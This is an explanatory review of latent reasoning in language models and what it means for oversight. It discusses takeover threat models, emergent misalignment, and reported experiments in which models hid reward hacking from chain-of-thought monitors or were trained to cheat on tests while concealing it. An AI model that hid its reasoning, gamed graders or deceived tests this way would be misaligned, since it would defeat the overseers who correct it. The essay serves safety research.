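Carlsmith thinks human concepts are more likely to structure what a language model wants if the model understands them before later training shapes its motives. A language model has to learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in its training, so those concepts are available by then. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make early humans care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without caring about it.

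There is good evidence that some of these concepts are not tied to particular words. The researchers who studied the Batkin question also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English, French and Chinese, for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the computation, 20 were active for all three prompts, although only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every language. They then suppressed the features for "opposite" and put in features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model responded with a synonym in whichever language it was using, but the researchers had to apply the new features at six times their natural strength.

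For a broader test, they translated paragraphs on many topics and recorded the set of features that each version activated. If A and B are the sets for two translations, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of features the two have in common divided by the number that either one activates. The overlap was high in the middle layers and low near the bottom and top of the stack, where the network converts words into concepts and back again. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. English still had a special status as the default output. In its plain-language summary, Anthropic describes the result as "a degree of conceptual universality". Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models on different mixtures of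 languages and likewise found highly similar features across languages, with separate machinery for producing each one.

If a model can use the same concept in three languages, it may be able to use it without any language. The location of the shared features suggests that this would be easier in some designs than in others. Coconut's continuous thoughts pass from the top of the stack to the bottom, which are the most language-specific parts of the network. A recurrent block like Huginn's sits in the middle, where more features are shared. This is only a conjecture, since the experiments tested ordinary models on three human languages, not on a code that a model had developed for itself.

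Character traits can also exist as internal features. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, it sometimes becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces part of the effect in GPT-4o. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into features, on the base model as it processed its pretraining text. They then looked for features that pushed the original chat model toward misalignment when artificially activated. The most powerful one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among attempts to trick the chat model, it was most active on those that tried to change the assistant's persona.

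This is promising for the carry-over argument because it shows that a model can learn something like a character from text, and that this character can affect the model's behavior through vectors. A feature that shapes the next token could presumably also shape the next continuous thought. But the character here is a villain, and if latent reasoners inherit the characters in human writing, they inherit the bad ones too. Good behavior would still depend on which character later training brings out.

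Carlsmith cautions that interpretability researchers find and report the features they can recognize, so a collection of human-like features is weak evidence about what else is in the network.

### Whether the inheritance lasts

A model can start with human concepts and lose them, as the drift argument predicts. Sheffield and colleagues point to a feature of training that could speed up this loss.

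Training algorithms calculate how a tiny change in each number would affect the result, but in an ordinary model they cannot carry that calculation back through the choice of a token. Reinforcement learning therefore has to try out text and favor what worked, which keeps the search mostly among things a pretrained model might write. With continuous thoughts, the algorithm can carry the calculation all the way back and adjust every number in a thought in whatever direction helps the layers that read it. Sheffield and colleagues worry that such changes would correspond to nothing a person could understand.

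They also think it matters whether a model is still training to predict human text while it learns to reason without words. That training continually pushes its written output toward ordinary language. Adding continuous thoughts after pretraining, as Coconut does, doesn't guarantee this. Ouro's training is closer to the safer arrangement, in which the model learns both together.

The second argument is therefore strongest for a model that has had little latent training since it learned from text, or that keeps learning from text throughout. It is much weaker for a model like the one in *AI 2027*, which trains for a long time on difficult tasks after it starts reasoning in neuralese, because evidence about inherited concepts at the start of that training can't show how many remain at the end.

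### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

Carlsmith's third argument asks what would follow if the concepts did drift. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose central argument he reconstructs roughly as follows:

1. Current techniques will produce AI systems driven by a tangle of alien motives that happened to earn high reward in training.
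2. What such a system wants most is a world that is almost worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent system of this kind could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. So if developers build superintelligence with current techniques, it will take over and produce such a world.

Carlsmith uses "human-like" narrowly, to describe motives built from human concepts. A machine devoted to making paperclips would qualify if its concept of a paperclip matched the human one. His essay is therefore relevant to latent reasoning, where the fear is that the concepts themselves will shift. He doubts the first premise, partly because of what models learn from human text, but finds it plausible enough to ask what would follow if it were true.

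He also grants that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong long-term goal would probably end badly. But he replies that developers only need an AI that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or escaping their control, not one they would trust to run the universe. Even if a takeover would serve one of the AI's many drives, its aversion to rogue methods and to the risk of failure could outweigh that drive, especially if its developers have left it few chances to succeed.

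He compares this with image recognition. Image classifiers make errors on specially altered pictures that would not fool a person, so they evidently do not recognize cats exactly the way people do. They still work well enough on most new photographs. Similarly, suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behavior throughout training. The two AIs will behave differently in some situations, but not necessarily in those where a lie would be dangerous. People's ideas of honesty also differ in odd hypothetical cases, and they can still trust each other in most real ones.

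The comparison works best if the AI uses schmonesty, its slightly different version of honesty, as a filter. To reject dishonest actions, a system only has to classify them correctly, much like deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. Errors in its concept of a cat would matter far more if it had to produce the most cat-like image possible. Even an AI that always chose the most schmonest action would lack the general reason to seize power that comes with pursuing a distant goal. Carlsmith notes that the literature contains arguments that slightly wrong goals lead to disaster under heavy optimization, but he has not seen a comparable argument about slightly wrong rules against going rogue.

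He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in systems smarter than people, and wants the first reasonably safe systems to help researchers find a better method. He also accepts that some AI systems will have to pursue long-term goals on instruction, and that this makes any rule that gets in the way more likely to fail. The system may find a harmful plan that the rule does not quite cover, or it may give the rule too little weight when the stakes are high.

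One difficulty on his list bears directly on latent reasoning. If an AI comes to understand the world in different terms, a rule it learned in the old terms may no longer apply as intended. In his example, an AI defines lying in terms of Newtonian physics and then has to apply that definition after it starts thinking in terms of quantum mechanics. Representational drift could cause the same problem by moving schmonesty further from honesty as the encoding changes.

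Much of his optimism also comes from how current models behave, and some of that evidence depends on reading their reasoning. He thinks it is informative that no model has yet concluded in its chain of thought that it is an alien with different aims and should scheme to take over. Overseers could not observe this by reading a transcript from a model that reasoned without words.

Developers could still test the system's behavior, and Carlsmith puts a lot of weight on such tests. He would like developers to evaluate a system thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it opportunities to do harm. This method can work without anyone understanding the system's concepts, but only if the system is not behaving well just to pass the test. He treats ruling out that kind of deception as a separate problem, which alien motives make harder. His argument shows that drift in a model's concepts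 need not be catastrophic, but it gives no way to tell from good behavior in tests whether a particular latent reasoner is safe or is hiding its aims.

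## The case that reasoning without words could be safer

A few writers think latent reasoning might become easier to oversee than written reasoning, because they expect written reasoning to become a poor guide to what models are doing as companies train them harder. They disagree that losing readable reasoning would be a clear step backward, which is how it looks if good behavior in tests cannot show whether a model is hiding its aims.

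The online essay *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* sets out most of this case, though its author thinks there is about an 80% chance that the main point is false. The essay compares a latent reasoner with an equally capable model that writes out its reasoning, so it sets aside the possibility that latent reasoning makes models more capable and therefore more dangerous. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* make a similar case, although their author still leans toward thinking latent reasoning is worse.

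### How training on answers could change the reasoning

According to the essay, few companies are likely to train on chains of thought deliberately. But a model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answers, so training it to sound cautious or agreeable in its answers may make its reasoning sound that way too. The model could gradually start writing its reasoning to make a good impression on whoever reads it.

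Reinforcement learning adds a second route, because it usually gives one score to a whole attempt. In simplified form, the update to the weights is

A × [∇ log p(reasoning | x) + ∇ log p(answer | x, reasoning)]

Here A is how much better the attempt scored than other attempts at the same prompt x, and ∇ is the change in the weights that would make the text more likely. Suppose a model plans a shortcut in its reasoning, takes it and loses points for the answer. A is then negative, so training makes both the answer and the plan less likely, even though the grader never saw the plan. The model might stop taking the shortcut, or it might keep taking it and just stop writing about it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites earlier experiments in which direct or indirect pressure of this kind changed written reasoning.

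The essay suggests that a change in how a model talks may carry over less to latent steps than to written ones, because a continuous thought has to hold a complex idea in one vector and so looks less like output than a written sentence does. The notes by iter.ca add that models can easily control what they write in a chain of thought. For example, Claude will reason in capital letters if a user asks it to. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not exist yet. A model that reasons in latent steps could not falsify a readable chain of thought, because it does not write one.

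This argument has two problems. The first is that the continuous thoughts in existing models are not very different from output. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often decode Coconut's thoughts with the same matrix the model uses to pick tokens, and iter.ca found something similar in a small Llama model trained on grade-school mathematics. If thoughts resemble output, they are easier to read, but they lose the separation that was supposed to protect them.

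The second problem is that training on answers affects latent steps, which are vectors, more directly than it affects words, even though a latent step may look less like the answer. Sheffield and colleagues pointed out that the training algorithm can carry its calculation back through every latent step and adjust each number in it.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google measured reward hacking in it, which means earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

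| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms | down 61% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If hacks increased as much as the signs of hacking did, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. An overseer searching for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse. Google cites this incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

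This confirms that written reasoning can become less honest within a single training run. But the penalty acted directly on the reasoning, whereas the essay is about pressure that spreads from the answers. In a comparable run, Google hid the model's thoughts from the grader, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. Strong spillover from the answers should have reduced those mentions too. One small run cannot rule out a slower effect over much longer training, but it suggests that hiding the reasoning from the grader gives a good deal of protection.

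The incident does not show that latent reasoning would escape the same pressure, because neither run involved a latent reasoner. The closest equivalent would be a penalty based on a probe that detects signs of cheating in a model's continuous thoughts. Training could reduce that penalty by changing the thoughts so that the probe misses those signs, and the gradient would give the direction of the change. The damage would also be harder to measure. Google could count silent hacks by comparing what the model did with what it wrote, but none of a fully latent reasoner's hacks would appear in written reasoning.

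### Whether written reasoning can recover

The essay also assumes that written reasoning will deteriorate whatever developers do. The training method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* puts this to the test by rewarding a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. The model makes n attempts at a prompt x. If attempt i has reasoning z_i and output o_i, its reward is

(1/|o_i|) × [log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k))]

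where |o_i| is the number of tokens in the output and the sum runs over the reasoning from all n attempts. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.8/0.25) ≈ 1.16. If the reasoning made no difference to the output, the reward would be zero. A further constraint limits changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought, so that the model cannot cheaply invent a private code.

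The researchers tried this on a model with 7 billion parameters that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. The repair training raised the share of cheating the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model only for writing longer reasoning raised detection to just 3.9%. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating after the repair, but the result suggests that written reasoning that has deteriorated can be partly restored.

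This method wouldn't do the same for latent reasoning, because training could make a vector more informative about the answer without making it easier for a person to read.

### Separate weights for thinking and output

If shared weights cause the spillover, developers could use different weights for thinking and for output. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* proposes this and suggests that using different weights in only the last few layers might be enough, without two entire models. The idea loosely follows an earlier proposal called Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser, but leaves out the paraphraser. In the earlier proposal, one model reasons, a second writes the answer that users see, and a third, the paraphraser, rewords the reasoning to remove hidden messages.

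The author thinks latent reasoners particularly need this. A model that writes out its reasoning uses its weights for two kinds of text, while a latent reasoner has to use the same weights to write text and to store its thoughts, which seem to be quite different tasks.

Separate weights would stop a change in the answering style from directly altering the part of the network that does the reasoning. The second route would remain, because the score for an answer still rewards or discourages the reasoning that led to it. In a latent reasoner, the gradient would also pass from the output layers through the thoughts to the reasoning weights, unless the developers blocked it. But a model that reasons in words could have separate weights too, and overseers could still read its chain of thought.

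### Whether one vector is easier to decode than many words

The essay's other argument assumes that heavy training will eventually make chains of thought illegible. An overseer would then have to interpret long strings of strange tokens whose meanings depend on each other. A model that reasons without words might pack the same thought into a single vector, which a good decoding tool could translate without needing the others. The author accepts that such a vector would probably hold several ideas at once, is unsure whether that would help or hurt, and calls this the weakest part of the case.

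Latent reasoners compress thoughts only modestly, and nothing in CODI's training makes each vector hold one complete thought. One reader doubted that they compress thoughts at all, since their main advantage is avoiding the information lost in picking a token. An overseer also cannot interpret the vectors in isolation, because the sixth thought may depend on all five before it, much as words in a sentence depend on each other.

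*Reflections on Neuralese* gives a more basic objection. A continuous thought goes straight back into the network, making it part of one extended forward pass, so it should be about as hard to translate as any other hidden state. Tokens also cover very little of the space of possible vectors, so a concept that is useful to the model may lie far from all of them and have no short, accurate wording.

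A fluent translation can also miss what matters. One approach translates a vector into the situation that produced it. But if a user asks for secure code, a plan to write it faithfully and a plan to deceive the user would both translate to the same request. The decoder that iter.ca trained on a small latent reasoner gave readings that were "mostly coherent but wrong".

Better decoders may solve some of these problems, but that would not make latent reasoning the safer choice. *Reflections on Neuralese* points out that tools capable of decoding continuous thoughts would probably work on ordinary models as well. An overseer of an ordinary model would then have both the decoded hidden states and the written reasoning. Another reader of the essay argued that written tokens force a computation to pass through states people can understand, while an unbroken latent computation can stay tangled.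 The same reader estimated that 99% of the reasoning in today's models already stays between the layers, and concluded that researchers need to learn to decode it either way.

### Learning from good answers instead of a grader

Another defender of neuralese accepts that vectors are harder to read than words but argues that they could be safer to train. The argument starts from the claim that a computer can reliably check a program or a formal proof, but training on such tasks tends to make a model smarter without making it kinder or more honest. Most tasks that involve values need a human or a reward model to judge the result, and a model can learn to fool the judge.

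This matters more if current models are prone to fooling graders. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research suggests that today's models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval and are not covertly pursuing long-term goals. Schoen also warns that a model with a real long-term goal could behave the same way as one that is only gaming a test.

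When a model is trained on examples of good answers, no grader scores its output, so it has no grader to deceive. A model often needs to reason before it answers, and continuous thoughts help because gradients can pass back through them. Developers could show a model a question and a good answer, let it reason in vectors, and adjust the entire chain to make the good answer more likely.

Critics replied that written reasoning can pursue the same objective. The probability that a model gives a good answer y to a question x is

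P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every chain of thought z that the model might write. Reinforcement learning can raise this probability by sampling chains and rewarding each one according to how likely it makes y. No reward model is necessary. The argument's author answered that one number per chain is much weaker guidance than a full gradient, and that companies would therefore turn to reward models or neuralese in practice. But the author did not claim that the same objective, pursued through reinforcement learning, would necessarily produce a less aligned model.

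If the objective is the same, any advantage in alignment must come from direct gradients tending to find better-behaved solutions, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence that they do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Settling this dispute would require a similar measurement for models trained on example answers with gradients passing through their continuous thoughts.

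The method also suits some tasks much better than others, as its defender acknowledges. Suppose a question has 1,000 equally good answers, such as ideas for a short story, and each training example shows one of them at random. A model that spreads its probability evenly has an average loss of log(1,000) ≈ 6.9. If the model uses its reasoning to settle on one idea and gives it 99% of the probability, with the rest spread over the others, the average loss rises to about 11.5. Training therefore discourages the model from choosing and developing one good idea, which is usually the purpose of thinking before writing.

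Reasoning without words also faces practical obstacles. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that gradients have tended to become unstable over long chains of recurrence, a problem researchers have known about for 30 years. Geiping and colleagues partly avoided this in Huginn by calculating gradients through only the last few loops, but as a result training does not directly correct the earlier ones.

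Companies want agents that use tools and pursue goals, and training them will still require reinforcement learning. The argument's author agrees, but expects latent reasoning to help there too, because thoughts can't mislead a grader that can't see them. Developers can get the same benefit with written reasoning by hiding it from the grader, as in Google's comparison run.

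## Whether training on text can shape reasoning that is not text

Training a latent reasoner on good answers only works if a score on the answer can change the reasoning that came before it. A short calculation shows that it can. Some critics, for example in the LessWrong post on alignment gradients, doubt that feedback on text can correct reasoning in vectors. They are wrong if they mean that the feedback can't reach the vectors. But many different vectors can lead to the same approved text, and feedback on the text doesn't distinguish between them.

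### How a score on the answer changes the thoughts

In their mathematics experiments, Hao and colleagues replaced one more written step with two continuous thoughts at each stage of Coconut's training. The loss was

loss = −Σ_i log p(y_i | x, z₁, …, z_L, y₁, …, y_{i−1})

where x is the question, the z's are the continuous thoughts, and the sum runs only over the text tokens y that come after the thoughts. For a solution with three steps, the first stage scores the second step, the third step and the answer. By the last stage the model has six thoughts, and the loss scores the answer alone. Hao and colleagues point out that this objective does not ask a thought to summarize the step it replaced. It only asks the thought to help predict the text that follows.

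The loss has no term for the thoughts themselves, but it depends on them, and they depend on the network's weights θ. The chain rule from calculus gives

d loss/dθ = ∂loss/∂θ + Σ_t (∂loss/∂z_t) × (dz_t/dθ)

The sum adds up the effect of the weights through every thought, and each dz_t/dθ includes the effect of earlier thoughts on later ones. For example, suppose a network has a single weight θ and produces two thoughts, z₁ = θx and z₂ = θz₁, with z₂ as its output. If x = 1 and θ = 2, the thoughts are 2 and 4. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to z₂ is 4 − 5 = −1. Raising θ changes z₂ directly at a rate of z₁ = 2, and indirectly, through z₁, at a rate of θ × x = 2. The full gradient is −1 × (2 + 2) = −4, and half of it comes through z₁, even though z₁ affects the loss only through z₂.

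The same is true of human ratings, because reinforcement learning only rescales the answer's gradient according to how good the answer was.

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, measured how much of the training signal reaches each latent step in a version of GPT-2 that they trained on grade-school mathematics with answers alone. They computed the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the six steps, and nearly all of it fell on the first. Shen and colleagues, who built CODI, had worried about the opposite problem, that the first step would receive too little signal because it is the furthest from the answer.

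Answer-only training also failed to produce useful reasoning. Two versions of the latent model scored 9.8% and 18.3%, compared with 18.7% for a model that answered directly and 43.1% for one that wrote out its steps. The latent thoughts also moved away from the embeddings of written reasoning. Chen and colleagues obtained 31.2% by removing the written steps in stages, as Coconut does, and clearing the training algorithm's memory of past gradients at the start of each stage. Without clearing it, their best score was 24.7%. So feedback can reach every thought, but whether it improves the later ones depends on how developers arrange the training.

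### What the score leaves undetermined

Suppose that a thought consists of two numbers, and that the rest of the network turns it into an output by multiplying them by 1 and 0 and adding the results. This readout, written (1, 0), gives 2 for the thought (2, 0) and also for the thought (2, 5). If the raters approve of 2, both thoughts earn the same score. The gradient with respect to the thought z is

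∂loss/∂z = (slope of the loss at the output) × (1, 0)

so its second coordinate is zero whatever the raters think of the answer. Now suppose that the model meets a new situation, in which the network reads the same thought with (1, −1).

| Thought | Output in training, readout (1, 0) | Output in the new situation, readout (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 5) | 2 | −3 |

Two models that looked identical throughout training now behave differently. The second number can also change during training despite its zero gradient, because the same weights produce all the thoughts. An update that improves another answer can move it, and nothing in the loss moves it back. Ramjee (2026) deliberately produced a case of this in *Ulterior Motives* by training a small model to have distinct latent states behind the same acceptable text.

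More varied training reduces this freedom. If training had also included the second situation, with 2 as the right output, the thought (2, 5) would have had an error of −5 and a gradient of (−5, 5). Training moves against the gradient, so it would have raised the first number and lowered the second. Only (2, 0) gives the right output in both situations. A direction in the space of thoughts therefore stays free only if no training example's output depends on it. The worrying directions for alignment are those that matter only in situations the developers did not think of or could not safely create.

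The loss does not require the model to use its latent steps. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, switched off the latent steps of a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B, and it still solved around 30% of grade-school mathematics problems. Shen and colleagues got about the same score from the same Llama model when they trained it to answer directly. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, most of the latent models that Cui and colleagues tested did about as well with no latent steps as with the usual number. When a model can answer without its latent steps, an approved answer is weak evidence about the reasoning in the vectors, because the answer may not have come from that reasoning.

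### What writing a step down changes

Ordinary language models have the same freedom. Their loss scores only tokens, so two hidden states that lead to the same token probabilities get the same score. Developers trained today's models to refuse dangerous requests under these conditions. If the two-number example proved that feedback on text could not align a latent reasoner, it would prove the same about every language model in use.

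The difference is how far an unscored part of a vector can carry into later steps. Suppose the model has to write a token after each step and chooses it with the readout (1, 0). Both (2, 0) and (2, 5) produce the token "2", and the next pass starts from the embedding of "2" in either case. The 5 can survive only in the vectors from lower layers that later passes look up. Coconut feeds the whole vector, including the 5, into the next pass. Whether the model has six thoughts or six hundred, later steps can build on a quantity that no training example tested.

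Written reasoning also lets training score a model's output at more points. In Hao and colleagues' tests on grade-school mathematics, the model that reasoned in writing produced about 25 tokens per problem, while the model that answered directly produced about two. Training on written solutions scores each of those 25 tokens, so every intermediate result has a target. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't use those targets, but the model still chooses a token at each step.

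### Keeping token choices near a reference model

Because a written step is a choice among tokens, it has a probability, and developers can use that probability to limit how far training changes a model. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the quantity to maximize as the average of

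r(x, y) − β KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

Here r is the reward model's score for the text y, π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to each possible text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In practice, software estimates the penalty at each token as

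β × [log π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_{<t})]

The penalty on a token is zero when the trained model and the reference model give it the same probability. If β is 0.1 and the trained model gives the token a probability of 0.5 while the reference model gives it 0.05, the penalty is 0.1 × log(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.23 points of reward. Ouyang and colleagues used a penalty of this kind for InstructGPT, to stop the model from exploiting errors in its reward model.

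The reference model carries a good deal of what the model learned from people. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it encodes fluency, the habit of following instructions and a sense of which responses are reasonable. The best possible policy under the penalty reweights the reference model's own probabilities:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

If one response is a million times less likely than another under the reference model, it needs a reward about 13.8 × β higher to become equally likely. At β = 0.1 that is about 1.4 points, so a large enough reward can still make very strange text likely despite the penalty.

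A continuous thought has no such probability. Given the question, Coconut and CODI compute exactly one vector at each step, so all the probability is on that vector. If the reference model's vector differs at all, the trained model's thought has zero probability under the reference model, and the penalty is infinite. If the two vectors match exactly, the penalty is zero. The training algorithm can't use either value to work out how to adjust the model. Developers can still apply the penalty to the answer, which is text, but the thoughts remain as unconstrained as before.

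They could add random noise to each thought to create a distribution. If both models use Gaussian noise with variance σ², the penalty becomes

‖z − z_ref‖² / (2σ²)

which is a measure of distance. With σ = 1, moving from (2, 0) to (2, 5) would cost 12.5, so this penalty does constrain the number that the readout missed. But the reference would itself be a latent reasoner. The penalty would preserve whatever code that model already used, whereas a penalty on written steps ties them to a model of human text.

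*Beyond Imitation* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning, describes methods that add this sort of noise. It leaves out the penalty so that training can find ways of reasoning that the model did not learn from examples.

Training on written reasoning also often omits the KL term, which keeps a model close to its base model. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe for reinforcement learning on chains of thought, leaves it out. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing it, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default method. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without this term, the objective makes no reference to the base model. This can lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier.

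DAPO limits each update by giving a token no further credit once its probability has risen by 28% since the last batch of attempts. But these rises can compound across batches, and ten rises of 28% multiply a probability by almost 12. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the penalty but replaces the reference with the current model at regular intervals, which prevents sudden collapse but still allows unlimited slow change.

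Developers of models that reason in text therefore have an anchor available but have sometimes chosen not to use it. Without it, a weaker tie remains, because the model learns only from text it was likely enough to write.

### Matching thoughts to written reasoning

Several designs replace the missing anchor with a direct comparison between latent and written reasoning. CODI does this in its loss, which has three parts:

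loss = L_written + L_latent + γ L_match

L_written trains the model to write out the solution and the answer. L_latent trains the same model to give the answer after six continuous thoughts. L_match compares the two at one token, the colon in "The answer is:", by taking the difference between the hidden states in every layer l:

L_match = (1/M) Σ_l |h_written^l − h_latent^l|

M is the number of layers. To close this gap, training changes only the latent version and holds the written version fixed. Most of CODI's gain from latent reasoning comes from matching the two. Built on GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7% of grade-school problems with the match and 24.5% without it, compared with 19.1% for a model that answered directly. Shen and colleagues also had to leave the last step out of the written solutions. With that step included, accuracy was only 31.7%, probably because the written version could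 copy the result from it, so its hidden state no longer held much of the reasoning.

Matching whole vectors is much stricter than matching answers. Comparing (2, 0) with (2, 5) as whole vectors gives a difference of 5, whereas the readout gave none. But CODI makes this comparison only at the colon, after the thoughts have finished, and its loss does not compare the thoughts themselves with anything. Any six thoughts that produce the right hidden state at the colon therefore match equally well.

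Chen and colleagues tried constraining each thought. They started from staged training and added one of two conditions. One pulled each thought toward the average embedding of the words in the step it replaced. The other trained a small decoder to recover the text of that step from the thought, with the penalty

−log D(S_t | z_t)

where D is the probability that the decoder gives to the written step S_t.

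| How they trained GPT-2 | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answers | 18.7% |
| Staged training, no condition on the thoughts | 31.2% |
| Thoughts close to the average word embedding | 23.2% |
| Decoder recovers each step from one vector | 34.9% |
| Decoder recovers each step from two vectors | 39.1% |
| Written reasoning | 43.1% |

This is good news for oversight because the condition that kept thoughts translatable also made the model more accurate. It suggests that developers of small models can keep latent reasoning close to words without losing performance. It is not known whether this holds for larger models, and the gain in accuracy may disappear once a latent reasoner can do better than the written solutions it learned from.

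A decoder is also a readout. If it reads only along the direction (1, 0), it recovers the same step from the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5). It forces the thought to include the content of the written step but doesn't restrict what else the thought contains. The training method in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) has the same limitation. It uses the model's own output layer to score each latent position on the corresponding token of a written solution. But the model answers from the vectors without converting them to those tokens, so it can use information that the tokens would have left out.

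Tighter supervision does at least make models depend on their thoughts. Cui and colleagues tested CoLaR, a method that trains each thought to match the average of several consecutive tokens' representations. Removing the latent steps cut its accuracy nearly to zero on grade-school mathematics and to about the level of guessing on the logic puzzles. But the supervision also reduced how many alternative solutions its thoughts kept open at once, and keeping alternatives open is one of the main reasons for wanting latent reasoning.

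All of these methods need a written solution to compare with. The long, difficult tasks that companies now train their models on may have no written solution, only a way to check the result.

### Reinforcement learning on latent steps

Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, tested whether checking results is enough. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one to reason in words and the other in six continuous thoughts, following Coconut's method. They then applied GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. It samples several attempts at the same question and gives each one the credit

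A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

GRPO needs token probabilities, so for the latent model they computed its loss on the text alone and relied on the gradient to adjust the thoughts. They also designed an alternative that scores the thoughts directly. They trained a simple classifier, called a value head, to predict from each thought whether the final answer would be right. Then they froze it and trained the rest of the model to produce thoughts that the value head scored highly.

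| Model | Grade-school problems solved within four attempts | Harder problems (MATH500) solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 76.0% | 32.0% |
| Written reasoning after GRPO | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Latent reasoning | 29.9% | 12.4% |
| Latent reasoning after GRPO | 24.1% | 14.0% |
| Latent reasoning after training on the value head | 30.1% | 13.2% |

The same training that clearly improved the written reasoner barely improved the latent one. Özeren and Assenmacher give two reasons. GRPO works by making useful intermediate words more likely, and the latent model writes none. GRPO also tends to lengthen chains of thought, but the number of latent steps was fixed. The setup also makes the latent thoughts deterministic, so all attempts at a question share the same thoughts and differ only in their last few words. Comparing the attempts therefore cannot reveal whether one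 line of thought works better than another.

Training on the value head avoids that problem but was unstable. The two-number example also applies here, because the value head is a single linear layer and its score depends on only one direction in each thought. If the value head had not been frozen, training could have maximized the score by changing the value head to rate every thought highly.

Later work got better results by adding randomness to the latent steps. *LEPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds controlled noise so that the model can explore different lines of reasoning. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) also redefines the latent step as a weighted blend of the embeddings of likely next tokens, for example 60% "add" and 40% "multiply", with random noise in the weights. Because the blend comes from probabilities over the vocabulary, a KL penalty against a reference model is possible again,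 and the method uses one.

Ordinary GRPO consistently made this sort of model collapse, partly because it averaged different successful first thoughts. If "add" and "multiply" both lead to correct solutions, rewarding both can push the first thought toward a mixture that leads to neither solution. A model that writes avoids this because it has to pick one word. Latent-GRPO therefore updates the first thought from only one of the successful attempts. On four sets of easier problems, it raised the average accuracy of a small Llama model from 50.5% to 58.3%, about level with GRPO on written reasoning. On harder problems, it raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 27.0% to 41.7%, compared with 37.5% for written reasoning, and the reasoning chains were less than a third as long.

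You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, kept the plain vectors of Coconut and CODI. They used dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the network's units, so that each pass gives a slightly different thought. From several passes they computed an average thought μ and a variance σ², and scored the thought z that the model had actually used as if it came from a Gaussian distribution:

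−(d/2) log(2πσ²) − ‖z − μ‖² / (2σ²)

where d is the number of coordinates. After a correct answer, training moves μ toward the thoughts that led to it, and after a wrong one it moves μ away. This rewards the whole vector, including any part that had nothing to do with the success. In (2, 5), the 5 would get as much credit as the 2. The loss has no term for distance from a reference model.

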